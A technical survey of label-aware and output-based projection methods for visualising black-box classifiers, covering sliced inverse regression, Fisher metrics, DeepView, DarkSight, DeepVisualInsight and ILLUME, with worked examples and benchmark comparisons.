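In the two-feature example where PCA lost the decision entirely, the ratio was 100, which puts that example in the unlucky 6%. If the model had classified by the sign of x₁ + x₂ instead, the first component would have correlated at 0.995 with the model's score and matched the model's class about 97% of the time. Artemiou and Li (2013) extended the theorem to responses that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs through a curve, which includes logistic regression.

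The argument is weakest in assuming that β favours no direction. Cloud height, for example, depends on the gap between two temperatures for a physical reason, even if that gap rarely varies much. The assumption also depends on the units of measurement, as PCA itself does. Li called the tendency modest, and expected that with p features the first component would have the highest correlation with a probability not much above 1/p. An analyst with access to the model can test it directly instead of relying on these odds.

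### Sliced inverse regression

Sliced inverse regression (SIR), which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, estimates the central subspace by reversing the usual question. It starts from an output and asks what the inputs with that output look like on average. For a black box the steps are:

1. Standardise the inputs, z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − m), so that every direction has variance 1 and the features are uncorrelated.
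2. Sort the inputs into slices with similar outputs, such as one slice per predicted class or per interval of probability.
3. Compute the average m̄ₛ of z within each slice s, and the share pₛ of inputs in it.
4. Form the matrix M = Σₛ pₛm̄ₛm̄ₛᵀ and take its leading eigenvectors w.
5. Convert each one back to the original features with u = Σ^(−1/2)w.

This works because the slice averages point only in relevant directions, as long as the inputs are symmetric enough. Suppose v is a direction at right angles to the central subspace of the standardised inputs z. Once the coordinates of z within that subspace are known, the output gives no further information about vᵀz. If the inputs are normally distributed, or have any other distribution with elliptical contours, vᵀz averages zero at every value of those coordinates. It therefore averages zero in every slice, so Mv = 0.

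When each slice is a class, SIR gives the same axes as LDA. As with LDA, h slices yield at most h − 1 directions. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (2018) points out that two classes therefore yield only one direction, which can reduce classification accuracy. This limit is serious with true labels, but a black box also returns probabilities, which an analyst can divide into more slices. Suppose both features follow standard normal distributions in the model above, where x₁ sets the confidence. If the slices are the predicted classes, their averages differ only in x₂, so SIR finds only x₂. With three slices, for probabilities below 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9, the average x₁ is positive in the two confident slices and negative in the middle one, so SIR also finds x₁.

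The symmetry condition can fail. Glaws and colleagues warn that when inputs are spread evenly over a box, SIR can give weight to directions that the function ignores. Someone studying a model whose inner workings are hidden can avoid this by drawing artificial inputs from a bell curve and running the model on them. But the result then describes the model only on those inputs, some of which may not resemble any real applicant.

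### A decision that the averages miss

The harder failure involves directions that the model does use. The rule from the earlier example puts an input in class A when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and in class B otherwise. Suppose both features follow independent standard normal distributions, and the input has eight more features of the same kind that the model ignores. The central subspace is the plane of x₁ and x₂, because neither feature alone carries any information about the class.

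Like LDA, SIR finds no direction here, because each input (x₁, x₂) cancels its mirror image (−x₁, −x₂) in the class averages, so M is zero. On real samples the averages differ slightly by chance, so both methods still return a direction, but the eight ignored features influence it in proportion to their share of the noise. Slicing by probability does not help if the model's probability is a function of the product x₁x₂, since mirror images then have equal probabilities. Glaws and colleagues use the function y = x₁x₂ to make the same point.

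The classes do differ in their correlations. Within class A, the average of x₁x₂ is 2/π, or about 0.64, and within class B it is about −0.64. Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), a companion method from 1991, uses this difference. It computes the covariance matrix Cₛ of the standardised inputs in each slice and averages (I − Cₛ)², where I is the identity matrix. The result has 0.41 on the diagonal for x₁ and x₂ and zero everywhere else, so SAVE recovers the right plane. However, it needs more data than SIR, because covariances are harder to estimate than averages.

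Boonstra and colleagues argue that analysts should rank directions by how well they separate the classes rather than by eigenvalue. For two classes they use the t-statistic, the difference between the class averages divided by its standard error. This can improve the choice of directions when the averages differ, but in the product example the true class averages are equal along every direction, so the ranking would again depend on chance. Li points to a similar case in real data, a breast cancer dataset in which the groups differ mainly in their spread.

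### Asking the model for its gradients

A black box offers a more direct route, because an analyst can change an input slightly and see what happens to the output. The gradient ∇b(x) lists how fast one class probability changes as each feature increases. If b(x) = g(Uᵀx), the chain rule gives

∇b(x) = U∇g(Uᵀx),

so every gradient is a combination of the columns of U. To collect the gradients from many inputs, the analyst averages their outer products:

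C = E[∇b(x)∇b(x)ᵀ].

For a unit vector v, vᵀCv is the average squared slope of the output along v. It is zero only if the output never changes along v. For a smooth model on a convex region, the eigenvectors of C with non-zero eigenvalues therefore span the central subspace, even if the inputs are not symmetrically distributed. With several classes, the analyst computes a matrix C for each class probability and adds them up.

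In the product example, let the model's probability be b = 1/(1 + exp(−x₁x₂)). Its gradient is b(1 − b) times (x₂, x₁), with zeros for the other eight features. The average gradient is zero because the gradients at mirror-image points again cancel. C avoids this by squaring the gradients before averaging. Its diagonal entries for x₁ and x₂ are equal and positive, and all its other entries are zero, so it identifies the plane of x₁ and x₂.

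None of this requires true labels, but it does require many runs of the model. To approximate the gradient at x, we raise each feature by a small step and divide the change in output by the step. This takes one run per feature plus one at x itself, so a thousand MNIST digits would need 785,000 runs. *Nonlinear Multiple Response Regression and Learning of Latent Spaces* (Tian, Wu and Feng, 2025) builds on Stein's lemma, which avoids the extra runs. When inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average of b(x)x equals the average gradient, so ordinary outputs are enough. In the product example, y = x₁x₂, the gradients cancel when averaged, but the paper's second-order version averages b(x)(xxᵀ − I), which gives the average matrix of second derivatives. For this example, the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1 in the plane of x₁ and x₂, so the method finds that plane.

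Gradients are of little use when a classifier's output changes in jumps. A predicted class is constant except at the decision boundary, and a decision tree's probabilities are constant between splits, so nearly all their gradients are zero. A finite difference with a larger step can cross a split, but the result then depends on the step size. The ranking of directions also depends on the features' units, so it makes sense to standardise the features first.

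Once a method has ranked the directions, the analyst must still decide how many to keep. In *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one predictor on the first d coordinates and another on a generous maximum number, then compare their errors on held-out data. They raise d from zero until a statistical test finds no significant gap. With cross-entropy, an error measure for probabilities, this procedure estimates the dimension of the central subspace. In the product example, x₁ doesn't reduce the error until x₂ is added, so comparing d coordinates with d + 1 instead of the maximum could stop too early. An analyst could apply the test to a model's outputs to check whether a two-dimensional plot leaves out information about them.

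### When labelled examples are few

Label-aware methods can fail because of a shortage of data as well as the shape of the decision. In *PCA versus LDA*, Martínez and Kak (2001) compared the two methods on photographs of 50 people. They trained on two of each person's seven pictures and tested on the other five, repeating this for all 21 possible pairs. They gave each test picture the identity of its nearest training picture in the latent space. They also tested PCA without its first three components, which mostly reflect lighting.

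| Latent dimensions | PCA best | PCA without first three best | LDA best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | 19 |

Martínez and Kak compared LDA with two versions of PCA for recognising people in photographs. With two training pictures per person, LDA beat both versions of PCA in barely half of the splits in two dimensions, the size of a typical plot, and lost most of the splits in three. Two pictures give little information about how much one person's photographs vary, so LDA can pick a direction that separates the training pictures well but the people poorly. LDA did this badly even though the comparison favoured it. It needs a preliminary PCA step when pixels outnumber pictures, and for each result Martínez and Kak chose the size of that step that gave the best recognition rate. When they trained on 13 pictures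 per person and tested on 13 taken two weeks later, LDA did better than PCA.

An analyst who uses model outputs as the labels can usually avoid this shortage.

### What nonlinear projections add, and the limit of two dimensions

A nonlinear projection can keep the class information in fewer coordinates than the central subspace has dimensions. In the product example, no single linear direction carries any information about the class, but the coordinate x₁x₂ determines it. This product averages 0.64 in one class and −0.64 in the other, so even LDA succeeds once it is included as a feature. Kernel SIR, which Zhang and colleagues include in their comparison, succeeds without anyone having to specify the product. It describes each input by its similarities to the training inputs and runs SIR on those similarities, which can capture nonlinear relationships. The drawback is that a viewer can no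 longer read a position on the plot as a weighted sum of features.

No continuous map to the plane can keep the classes apart for every classifier. If inputs have three features, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that any such map sends some pair of opposite points on a sphere around an input to the same place. A classifier whose boundary passes between those two points puts them in different classes, and the map cannot show the difference. The same argument applies to a single classifier with four or more classes if three of its probabilities can vary independently. No two inputs on some small sphere then have the same probabilities, but the map still sends two of them to the same place.

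A map can easily keep the predicted classes by giving each class its own spot, but it then loses the borders between classes. Ten classes have 45 pairs, and in a space of many dimensions every pair can share a border, for example when the classes are bell-shaped with equal covariance and their centres are all equally far apart. *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) shows that in the equal-covariance case a small linear subspace keeps the best possible classification rule. With ten classes, that subspace can need nine dimensions. On a flat map where each class is one connected region, the borders form a planar graph, which is a graph that can be drawn without crossing lines. A planar graph on ten points has at most 24 links, so at least 21 of the 45 borders must be missing from such a map.

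## How can a projection be built from the classifier's own outputs?

UMAP and many other projection methods need only the distances between inputs. An analyst can keep the method and change the distance, so that two inputs count as far apart when the model's output changes between them. Such a distance can depend on different features in different parts of the input space, whereas a linear projection uses the same directions everywhere.

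### Distances that ignore irrelevant change

Samuel Kaski and colleagues proposed such a distance in 2001, in work on bankruptcy data, and called the idea learning metrics. Peltonen, Klami and Kaski explain in *Improved Learning of Riemannian Metrics for Exploratory Analysis* (2004) that an unsupervised method cannot tell the variation that matters from structured noise. Their method therefore pairs each input with a class and counts a change in the input only to the extent that it changes the class probabilities.

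Let pᵣ(x) be the probability of class r. A small step dx then has the squared length dxᵀJ(x)dx, where

J(x) = Σᵣ ∇pᵣ(x)∇pᵣ(x)ᵀ / pᵣ(x).

J(x) is the Fisher information matrix, and the resulting distance is the Fisher metric. The gradient method in the previous section averages similar products over all inputs to find one set of directions, while the Fisher metric keeps a separate matrix for each input.

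The difference shows in the earlier model b(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x₂ · exp(x₁))), where x₂ decides the class and x₁ controls the confidence. At (0, 0), on the boundary, x₁ has no effect on the probability, so a step of 0.1 along x₁ has length zero, while the same step along x₂ has length 0.05. At (0, 1), both steps have length 0.044, and a small step that raises one feature and lowers the other by the same amount has length close to zero. Peltonen and colleagues show that with c classes, at most c − 1 independent directions change the class probabilities at any input, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

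For inputs that are further apart, the distance is the length of the shortest path between them. *Learning Riemannian Metrics* (2012) describes these lengths geometrically. The square roots of the class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1. Doubling these coordinates gives a sphere of radius 2, where the Fisher distance between two lists of probabilities is the length of the arc that joins them. With two classes, certainty of one class and certainty of the other are a quarter of a circle apart, so any smooth path from one to the other is at least π long.

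The shortest path is usually too hard to find exactly, so Peltonen and colleagues offer three approximations. The fastest applies the matrix at one of the two inputs to the whole distance and ignores how the matrix changes between them. A better one follows the straight line between the inputs and recomputes the matrix at several points along it. The most thorough also allows routes through other inputs in the dataset and finds the shortest by a graph search. The resulting distance is never larger than the straight-line distance, but the running time grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

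The same metric can guide a linear projection. Peltonen and Kaski (2004), in *Discriminative Components of Data*, look for the components that best predict the class, and find that with enough data these are the principal components in the Fisher metric. *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis* (2025) describes each class by a bell curve and picks the linear features that place these curves furthest apart, using a related distance. This method needs labelled data but no classifier, and it does not track how a model's outputs change from one input to the next.

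### The same metric with true labels and with model outputs

Peltonen and colleagues were exploring datasets rather than classifiers, so they estimated the class probabilities from recorded labels. In 2015, Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer applied the metric to trained classifiers in *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers*, so they could use either the true labels or the model's outputs.

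Class probabilities at x can be estimated from labels by counting every input in the dataset as a vote for its own class, with less weight the further it is from x. The time this takes grows with the square of the number of inputs. If a classifier already outputs smooth probabilities, those can be used instead. A decision tree has no useful gradients, but the same voting method can smooth its predicted classes.

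In one test, the inputs fill a three-dimensional ball, and one class forms a tube with a gap in it. A small classifier got 90% of the inputs right but treated the gap as part of the tube. When the metric used the true labels, the projection placed the two parts of the tube far apart, because the true class changes quickly across the gap. When the metric used the classifier's probabilities, the two parts lay close together, because those probabilities hardly change there. Only the second projection shows how the classifier handles the gap, and it led directly to the source of the error.

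The same happened with real data. A decision tree trained on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service classified only 66% of new images correctly. Some 8s lay among the 9s in the map based on the tree's predicted classes, but not in the map based on the true labels. Someone with only the second map would not have suspected that the tree had particular trouble with those two digits.

Schulz and colleagues also studied a classifier that stores two typical examples of each digit and compares new images with them. In a projection based on its outputs, the two examples coincided for seven of the ten digits, which suggested that the second example was unnecessary. They retrained the classifier with one example per digit, and its accuracy on new images fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%.

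### DeepView: adding up changes along a line

The voting method doesn't work well on images because they have too many pixels. Schulz and colleagues later developed DeepView for neural networks. It compares the model's outputs at pairs of points, so the analyst only has to be able to run the model and needs neither votes nor gradients.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two lists of probabilities p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

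d_JS(p, q) = √(½ Σᵣ pᵣ ln(pᵣ/mᵣ) + ½ Σᵣ qᵣ ln(qᵣ/mᵣ)).

Identical outputs are at distance 0. If the model assigns two inputs to different classes, each with probability 1, the average of the outputs gives each of these classes a half, both sums equal ln 2, and the distance is √(ln 2), or about 0.83. In a two-class model, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.014 apart, and probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are 0.43 apart. The same change in probability produces a larger distance near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. A change from 0.990 to 0.999 has length 0.046, about seven times that of a change from 0.500 to 0.509. Decision preservation uses plain differences, so it would treat the two changes as equal.

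An analyst could apply this distance directly to the outputs of two inputs, but then all inputs with the same output would fall on one point, as described earlier. Schulz and colleagues add that comparing only the two outputs cannot show whether the inputs lie in the same region of a class or in separate regions.

For example, suppose inputs have a single feature between 0 and 1, and the model is certain of class B from 0.4 to 0.6 and certain of class A everywhere else. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 have the same output, so their endpoint distance is 0, as it is for 0.2 and 0.3. But any path from 0.2 to 0.8 has to enter and leave the class B region. Each crossing adds 0.83, so the path has length 1.67, while the path from 0.2 to 0.3 has length 0.

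DeepView measures distance along paths for this reason, and it avoids the collapse by mixing in the ordinary distance between inputs. A short step from s to t has length

(1 − λ) d_JS(b(s), b(t)) + λ‖s − t‖,

where the mixing parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. The length of a path is the limit of the total as the steps get shorter, and the distance between two inputs is the length of the shortest path. The strip example uses λ = 0, which counts only changes in the output. At λ = 1, the distance is the ordinary one and the projection is plain UMAP.

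### What the straight line gets wrong

In practice, DeepView follows the straight line from x to y in n equal steps, through the points s₀ = x, s₁ and so on up to sₙ = y. The ordinary parts of the steps add up to the ordinary distance, which leaves

d(x, y) ≈ (1 − λ) Σᵢ d_JS(b(sᵢ₋₁), b(sᵢ)) + λ‖x − y‖.

The steps must be short enough not to skip any change. If the strip of class B ran only from 0.52 to 0.56, four equal steps from 0.2 to 0.8 would land on 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 and skip the strip. The distance at λ = 0 would then be 0.

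The number of steps also matters when the output changes gradually. Suppose the probability of class A falls smoothly from 1 to 0. If the analyst compares only the two ends, the crossing adds 0.83 to the path distance. Adding a point at probability 0.5 raises this to 0.93, and with ever finer steps it approaches π/√8, or about 1.11. Schulz and colleagues prove that for a smooth classifier and λ = 0, the Fisher distance is exactly √8 times the path distance. This agrees with the Fisher length of a full crossing, which is π. The path distance also works for a model that returns only predicted classes. At λ = 0, it is then 0.83 times the number of crossings.

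The straight-line approximation can overestimate the distance between two inputs of the same class. Suppose inputs have two features, and class B occupies a small disc between two inputs of class A. The classifier's output doesn't change along a path around the disc, so the exact distance at λ = 0 is 0. The straight line goes through the disc and gives 1.67, as if the two inputs were in separate regions. The approximation thus loses some of the information that path lengths were supposed to add. The graph search that Peltonen and colleagues describe could find a path around the disc if the dataset contained inputs along it. Schulz and colleagues prefer the straight line as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

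The points on the line may also be unlike any real input. For example, the midpoint between a photograph of a ship and one of a bird is the two images overlaid, and the model's outputs on such blends count towards the distance.

The effect of λ depends on the units of the data. For two image datasets, Schulz and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 and settled on 0.65, the largest that did not noticeably reduce how well neighbours in the plot predicted the network's class. A λ of 0.65 does not mean that ordinary distance contributes 65% of the total, since the two parts have different units. A sudden crossing adds 0.35 × 0.83 = 0.29, as much as 0.45 units of ordinary distance. If an analyst recorded pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 and kept the same λ, ordinary distances would grow 255-fold and crossings would hardly affect the total.

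### From distances to a plot

UMAP then uses these distances to find each input's neighbours and weight its links to them. This goes further than supervised UMAP, which still chooses neighbours by ordinary distance. With DeepView's distances, an input near the boundary can get different neighbours, drawn from its own side of the boundary. UMAP still rescales the distances around every input, so a viewer cannot read a length such as 1.67 off the finished plot. DeepView also uses an inverse projection to colour the background by the model's predictions.

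Schulz and colleagues tested whether such a plot could expose a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the training data. They added a small pattern to some pictures of one kind of clothing and changed their labels to another kind. The network they trained on these data still classified 90% of clean test pictures correctly, so its accuracy was little help in detecting the backdoor. They then projected 600 test pictures, 20 of which had the pattern. Some bags unexpectedly lay next to the trousers. Looking more closely at that area, they found bags that had the pattern in one corner and that the network classified as trousers.

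*Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) extends the method beyond images, using it to visualise language models that convert text into lists of numbers.

### DarkSight: positions that reproduce the probabilities

*Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) introduces DarkSight, which places inputs in the plane so that a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the classifier, can reproduce the classifier's probabilities from their positions. It does not measure distances between inputs.

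The surrogate represents each class r as a cloud in the plane. The cloud has a centre, a spread and a weight wᵣ, and its density tᵣ(z) falls off with distance from the centre more slowly than a bell curve. At a latent point z, the surrogate gives class r the probability

aᵣ(z) = wᵣtᵣ(z) / Σₖ wₖtₖ(z).

Training adjusts the clouds and the position zᵢ of every input together to make the surrogate's probabilities match the black box's. The mismatch for one input, with black-box probabilities p and surrogate probabilities a, is

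½ Σᵣ (pᵣ − aᵣ) ln(pᵣ/aᵣ),

and DarkSight minimises its average over all inputs.

The method uses the full list of probabilities because the less likely classes are informative too. Xu and colleagues give the example of two images that a network classifies as a cat with probability 0.95. The second most likely class is a dog, with probability 0.03, for one image and an aeroplane for the other. The output with the aeroplane is stranger and may be less reliable. DarkSight can place the two images apart. In its plot of a digit classifier, an image with probabilities of 0.52 for "5" and 0.44 for "0" lies at the edge of its cluster, while typical digits lie near the centres.

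The features affect the positions only through the outputs, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. DarkSight therefore does not prevent the collapse that DeepView uses λ to avoid. A two-class model's outputs vary along only one dimension, while the plot has two. The surrogate's probability is typically the same all along a curve, so a point's place on that curve carries no information about the model. The plot can show more about the model when there are many classes.

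Xu and colleagues tested DarkSight on 10,000 held-out images from each of three datasets. The surrogate predicted the same class as the network for 99.9% of the images in MNIST (handwritten digits), 99.7% in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 99.9% in CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Two coordinates per image are therefore enough to recover the network's predicted class for nearly all the images in a given set. The test does not establish whether the surrogate could predict the network's answer from a new image, because DarkSight fits each position to the output that the surrogate then has to reproduce.

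### Why projections of hidden layers can mislead

Many analysts project a neural network's hidden layers instead of its outputs. A hidden layer is the list of numbers the network calculates at one of the stages before the output. Analysts often project the last hidden layer with t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together much as UMAP does.

Xu and colleagues warn that these plots often show cleanly separated clusters even when many inputs lie near the decision boundary, so a viewer could conclude that the network is confident about every input. In their CIFAR-10 test, DarkSight arranged the images between the bird and aeroplane clusters along a curve, along which the probability of one class fell smoothly as that of the other rose. One stretch of the curve contained 38 images that the network was unsure about. The t-SNE plots crowded these images into a small area, where a viewer would hardly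 notice them.

The quality of a plot depends partly on which numbers the analyst projects. On the MNIST digits, neighbours in the t-SNE plot had more similar outputs when Xu and colleagues gave t-SNE the classifier's probabilities instead of its last hidden layer. For small neighbourhoods, t-SNE on probabilities did better on this measure than DarkSight. They still found it worse than DarkSight at separating confident from uncertain predictions and at revealing unusual outputs. But they judged all the plots by four properties that had also guided DarkSight's design, which gives DarkSight an advantage.

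*Decision Potential Surface* (2025), a study of decision boundaries in large language models, still applies ordinary UMAP to the last hidden layer and uses the outputs only to draw a surface over the projection. It calculates all its numerical results at the actual inputs, so they don't depend on the picture.

### DeepVisualInsight: adding inputs near the boundary

*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also projects a hidden layer, but it adds artificial inputs near the decision boundary so that the layout has to include the boundary. It produces a new map after each pass through the training data to show how an image classifier learns.

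Yang and colleagues make a boundary sample by blending two images that the classifier puts in different classes. If the output varies continuously, some blend lies on the boundary, and a binary search finds it by repeatedly halving the range of possible proportions. A blend counts as close enough when the two largest class scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differ by at most 0.1. They cap one image's share at 0.4 to keep the blend closer to a real picture. They favour pairs of classes that have few samples so far and pairs for which earlier searches succeeded. In their experiments, they made one boundary sample for every ten training images.

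The neighbour graph then links each training image to its nearest training images and, separately, to its nearest boundary samples. It also links boundary samples to one another. The method measures distances in the hidden layer. A neural network learns to place the points using UMAP's objective, so it can also place new images directly. A second network learns to reconstruct the hidden layer from the two coordinates. Its training gives more weight to errors in the hidden-layer values that most affect the two largest class scores, which the method identifies from the gradients. To keep successive maps comparable, training starts from the previous map's networks and penalises large changes to them.

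When Yang and colleagues gave ordinary UMAP the same boundary samples, it kept far fewer of each image's nearest boundary samples close to that image. The boundary samples alone are therefore not enough, and the separate links to them probably matter.

In one case study, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were given wrong labels. On the maps from early in training, these images stayed in the region of their original class. Later, some of them moved into the region of their wrong label. An analyst could see the difference because each point's colour showed its recorded label and the background colour showed the model's prediction.

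### Access to the model and computing cost

The methods differ in what they need from the model and in how their cost grows with the number of inputs.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher metric with voting | Predicted classes | At least the square of the number of inputs |
| Fisher metric from the model | Smooth probabilities and their gradients | Square of the number of inputs, for all pairs |
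| DeepView | Probabilities or classes, including at points between inputs | Square of the number of inputs |
| DarkSight | Probabilities for the inputs in the plot | Proportional to the number of inputs |
| DeepVisualInsight | A hidden layer, class scores, gradients and outputs for blended images | Roughly proportional in the reported timings |

DeepView took about 90 seconds to calculate the distances between 600 images (179,700 pairs) on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. At the same speed, 10,000 images would take about seven hours, because they form 278 times as many pairs. Schulz and colleagues note that approximate methods like those in UMAP could in principle shorten the calculation.

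Yang and colleagues found that DeepView took 1,305 seconds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while DeepVisualInsight took about 20. With all 50,000 training images, DeepVisualInsight took 793 seconds, about 40 times as long for 50 times as many images.

Limited access to a classifier can rule out a method, however fast it is. A bank that rents a lending model from another company may receive only the probabilities, in which case it can't use DeepVisualInsight. If the company also charges for every run, DeepView becomes expensive, because 600 applicants and ten steps per line require about 1.6 million runs, compared with 600 for DarkSight.

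## Do label-aware projections match the classifier's decisions better when measured?

DeepView and similar methods use the model's outputs to place the points, so their plots should match the model better than PCA or UMAP plots. Researchers have tested this with three scores, based on the order of distances, nearest neighbours and surrogates, but the scores can give conflicting results for the same plot.

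### What the scores reward

As described earlier, decision preservation is the share of triplets of inputs i, j and k for which the statements

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ < ‖zᵢ − zₖ‖ and ‖b(xᵢ) − b(xⱼ)‖ < ‖b(xᵢ) − b(xₖ)‖

are both true or both false. Feature preservation uses x in place of b(x). Points at random positions score about 0.5 on either measure, because each comparison is then a coin toss, and a perfect embedding scores 1. A score of 0.7 is therefore 40% of the way from chance to perfection.

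A plot can separate the predicted classes perfectly and still fall well short of 1. Suppose a two-class model is almost certain about every input, and a plot puts the classes in two distant clusters but arranges the inputs inside each cluster at random. If j and k belong to different classes, the plot always gets their order right. If they belong to the same class, their outputs are almost equal, and the plot gets the order right half the time. With a share q of the inputs in one class, the score is

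0.5 + q(1 − q).

This is 0.75 when the classes are equal in size and 0.59 when one class holds a tenth of the inputs, so scores from datasets with different class sizes are hard to compare.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is more local. It measures how often the class the classifier gives an input can be predicted correctly from the closest points in the plot. Surrogate accuracy measures how well a surrogate model, such as a logistic regression or a decision tree, imitates the classifier from the latent coordinates alone, so it depends on the choice of surrogate as well as on the embedding.

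For example, suppose a one-dimensional plot has all of class B at 0 and class A in two equal clusters at −1 and 1, with half the inputs in each class. Nearest neighbours and a decision tree both predict the model's class perfectly, since the tree can cut the line twice. A logistic regression can cut it only once, so it gets at most 75% right. Decision preservation is 0.625, because each cluster of class A lies closer to class B than to the other half of its own class.

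That low score does not necessarily mean the plot is wrong. In the earlier strip example, the model's class B region lies between two regions of class A, and DeepView is designed to keep those two regions apart. Decision preservation compares the outputs only at the inputs, so it counts the separation as an error.

A high score can also be misleading. The embedding z = b(x) usually scores very well on all three measures, even though it shows nothing about the features.

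Researchers can also calculate nearest-neighbour and surrogate accuracy with true labels, and two of the four experiments below do so.

| Experiment | What the positions should match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Piaggesi and colleagues, tables of mixed features | Outputs of tree-based black boxes | Decision preservation, surrogate accuracy |
| Schulz and colleagues, colour photographs | Classes predicted by a neural network | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
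| Jorgensen and colleagues, molecules, materials and digits | True labels | Accuracy of a logistic regression |
| Zhang and colleagues, clothing and simulated data | True labels | Nearest-neighbour error |

### ILLUME: a matrix for each input

The broadest of the black-box comparisons comes from Piaggesi and colleagues, who ran it to test ILLUME, their method for deriving explanations from an embedding. An ordinary linear projection multiplies every input by the same matrix, z = Wx. ILLUME uses

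z = W(x)x,

where a three-layer neural network reads the input and produces the matrix W(x). Each latent coordinate is still a weighted sum of the input's features, but the weights can differ from one input to the next.

This lets ILLUME represent decisions that no single linear projection can. In the product example, the weights (x₂/2, x₁/2) give the coordinate z = x₁x₂, whose sign determines the class.

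ILLUME penalises weights that change quickly from one input to the next by adding the squared difference between W(x) and the slopes of z at x to its loss. The penalty is zero for a fixed matrix. In the product example, the slopes are (x₂, x₁), twice the weights, so the penalty averages 0.5 if both features follow standard normal distributions.

The main part of the loss concerns neighbourhoods. ILLUME converts the distances from input i to all the others into similarities that add up to 1:

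Sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²).

It does this separately for the inputs, the model outputs, the latent points and the matrices, which gives four sets of similarities, S_X, S_Y, S_Z and S_W. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(A‖B) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log(Aᵢⱼ/Bᵢⱼ) is zero when two sets match. Training minimises the average over all inputs of

KL(S_X‖S_Z) + KL(S_Z‖S_W) + λ KL(S_Y‖S_Z).

The first term keeps inputs with similar features together, the second gives neighbouring latent points similar matrices, and the third keeps inputs with similar outputs together. In the experiments λ is either 1 or 0, so it either includes the model's outputs or leaves them out.

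When λ is 1, the features and the outputs count equally. Suppose an input's similarities to two others are 0.9 and 0.1 by features but 0.1 and 0.9 by outputs. The latent similarities that minimise the first and third terms together are the averages, 0.5 and 0.5. ILLUME therefore balances the two rather than maximising decision preservation. It uses the outputs only in training, so it can place a new input without running the black box.

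Piaggesi and colleagues also trained a linear version that uses one matrix for all inputs. Comparing the two versions, each with and without the model's outputs, helps separate the effect of the outputs from that of the flexible encoder.

### Decision preservation on 18 datasets

Piaggesi and colleagues used XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost as the black boxes, all of which add up the results of many decision trees. They trained these models and the embeddings on 80% of each of 18 public datasets and evaluated them on the other 20%. They tried latent spaces of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and averaged each method's best scores across the datasets.

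| Method | Decision preservation without a class signal | With a class signal |
|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | 0.635 | 0.700 |
| Linear encoder | 0.634 | 0.670 |
| UMAP | 0.597 | 0.666 |

All three label-aware versions scored higher than all three unsupervised ones. Without the classifier's outputs, ILLUME and the linear encoder scored almost the same, so flexibility alone did little, but it helped once the encoder had the outputs. The linear encoder's lead of 0.004 over supervised UMAP is too small to matter, since the scores typically varied by 0.011 to 0.014 across settings and black boxes.

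Adding a class signal improved UMAP's score the most, by 0.069, but UMAP also had the lowest score without one. One likely reason for that low score is that most random triplets involve inputs that are far apart, and UMAP preserves large distances poorly.

The supervised UMAP result is hard to interpret because Piaggesi and colleagues say only that they trained it "in supervised setting", without specifying whether it received true labels or model outputs. The choice matters most on datasets such as wine, where the black-box models are often wrong. If UMAP received true labels, its score measures how well a projection made without the model's outputs matches the model. It still lacked the probabilities that ILLUME used if it received only predicted classes.

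ILLUME also had an advantage because its training objective resembles decision preservation. Its loss brings inputs with similar outputs together, and the score measures whether such inputs are close, although the loss uses cosine distance, which compares directions, and the score uses ordinary distance. The fairest measure of what the outputs add is therefore each encoder's own improvement, which was 0.065 for ILLUME and 0.036 for the linear version.

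The decision comparison includes neither PCA nor supervised PCA. The closest substitute for PCA is the linear encoder without outputs, which is also a linear projection that ignores classes. It scored 0.634. Jorgensen and colleagues compare supervised PCA with other methods on a toxicity dataset, but they use true labels, so none of the four experiments tests supervised PCA against a black box.

The best scores may come from projections with up to 32 dimensions, so they don't directly describe a two-dimensional plot. Scores varied little across settings, which suggests that the number of dimensions usually made little difference. But Piaggesi and colleagues measure variation by the median deviation, which could stay small even if scores fell sharply only at two dimensions.

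### Feature preservation without a class signal

PCA scored highest on feature preservation (0.986), followed by ILLUME without outputs (0.937), the linear encoder without outputs (0.933) and UMAP (0.739). PCA scored 1.000 on 12 of the 18 datasets, probably because a PCA with as many components as features only rotates the data, which leaves every distance unchanged. A two-dimensional PCA plot would usually score lower.

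Piaggesi and colleagues report feature preservation only for the unsupervised methods, so their results don't show how much of it ILLUME loses in exchange for better decision preservation. ILLUME probably preserves features less well, because the two aims in its loss function conflict wherever similarity in features doesn't match similarity in outputs.

### How much the datasets differ

The detailed results cover 36 combinations of dataset and black box, with either LightGBM or XGBoost as the black box. Giving ILLUME the model's outputs raised its decision preservation in 34 of them. The largest gain was from 0.613 to 0.743, on a dataset of Australian credit applications with LightGBM. On the wine data with the same model, the score rose only from 0.536 to 0.550. The linear encoder improved in 29 combinations, got worse in five and stayed the same in two. It scored higher than ILLUME in seven,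 so ILLUME's separate matrix for each input is not always worthwhile.

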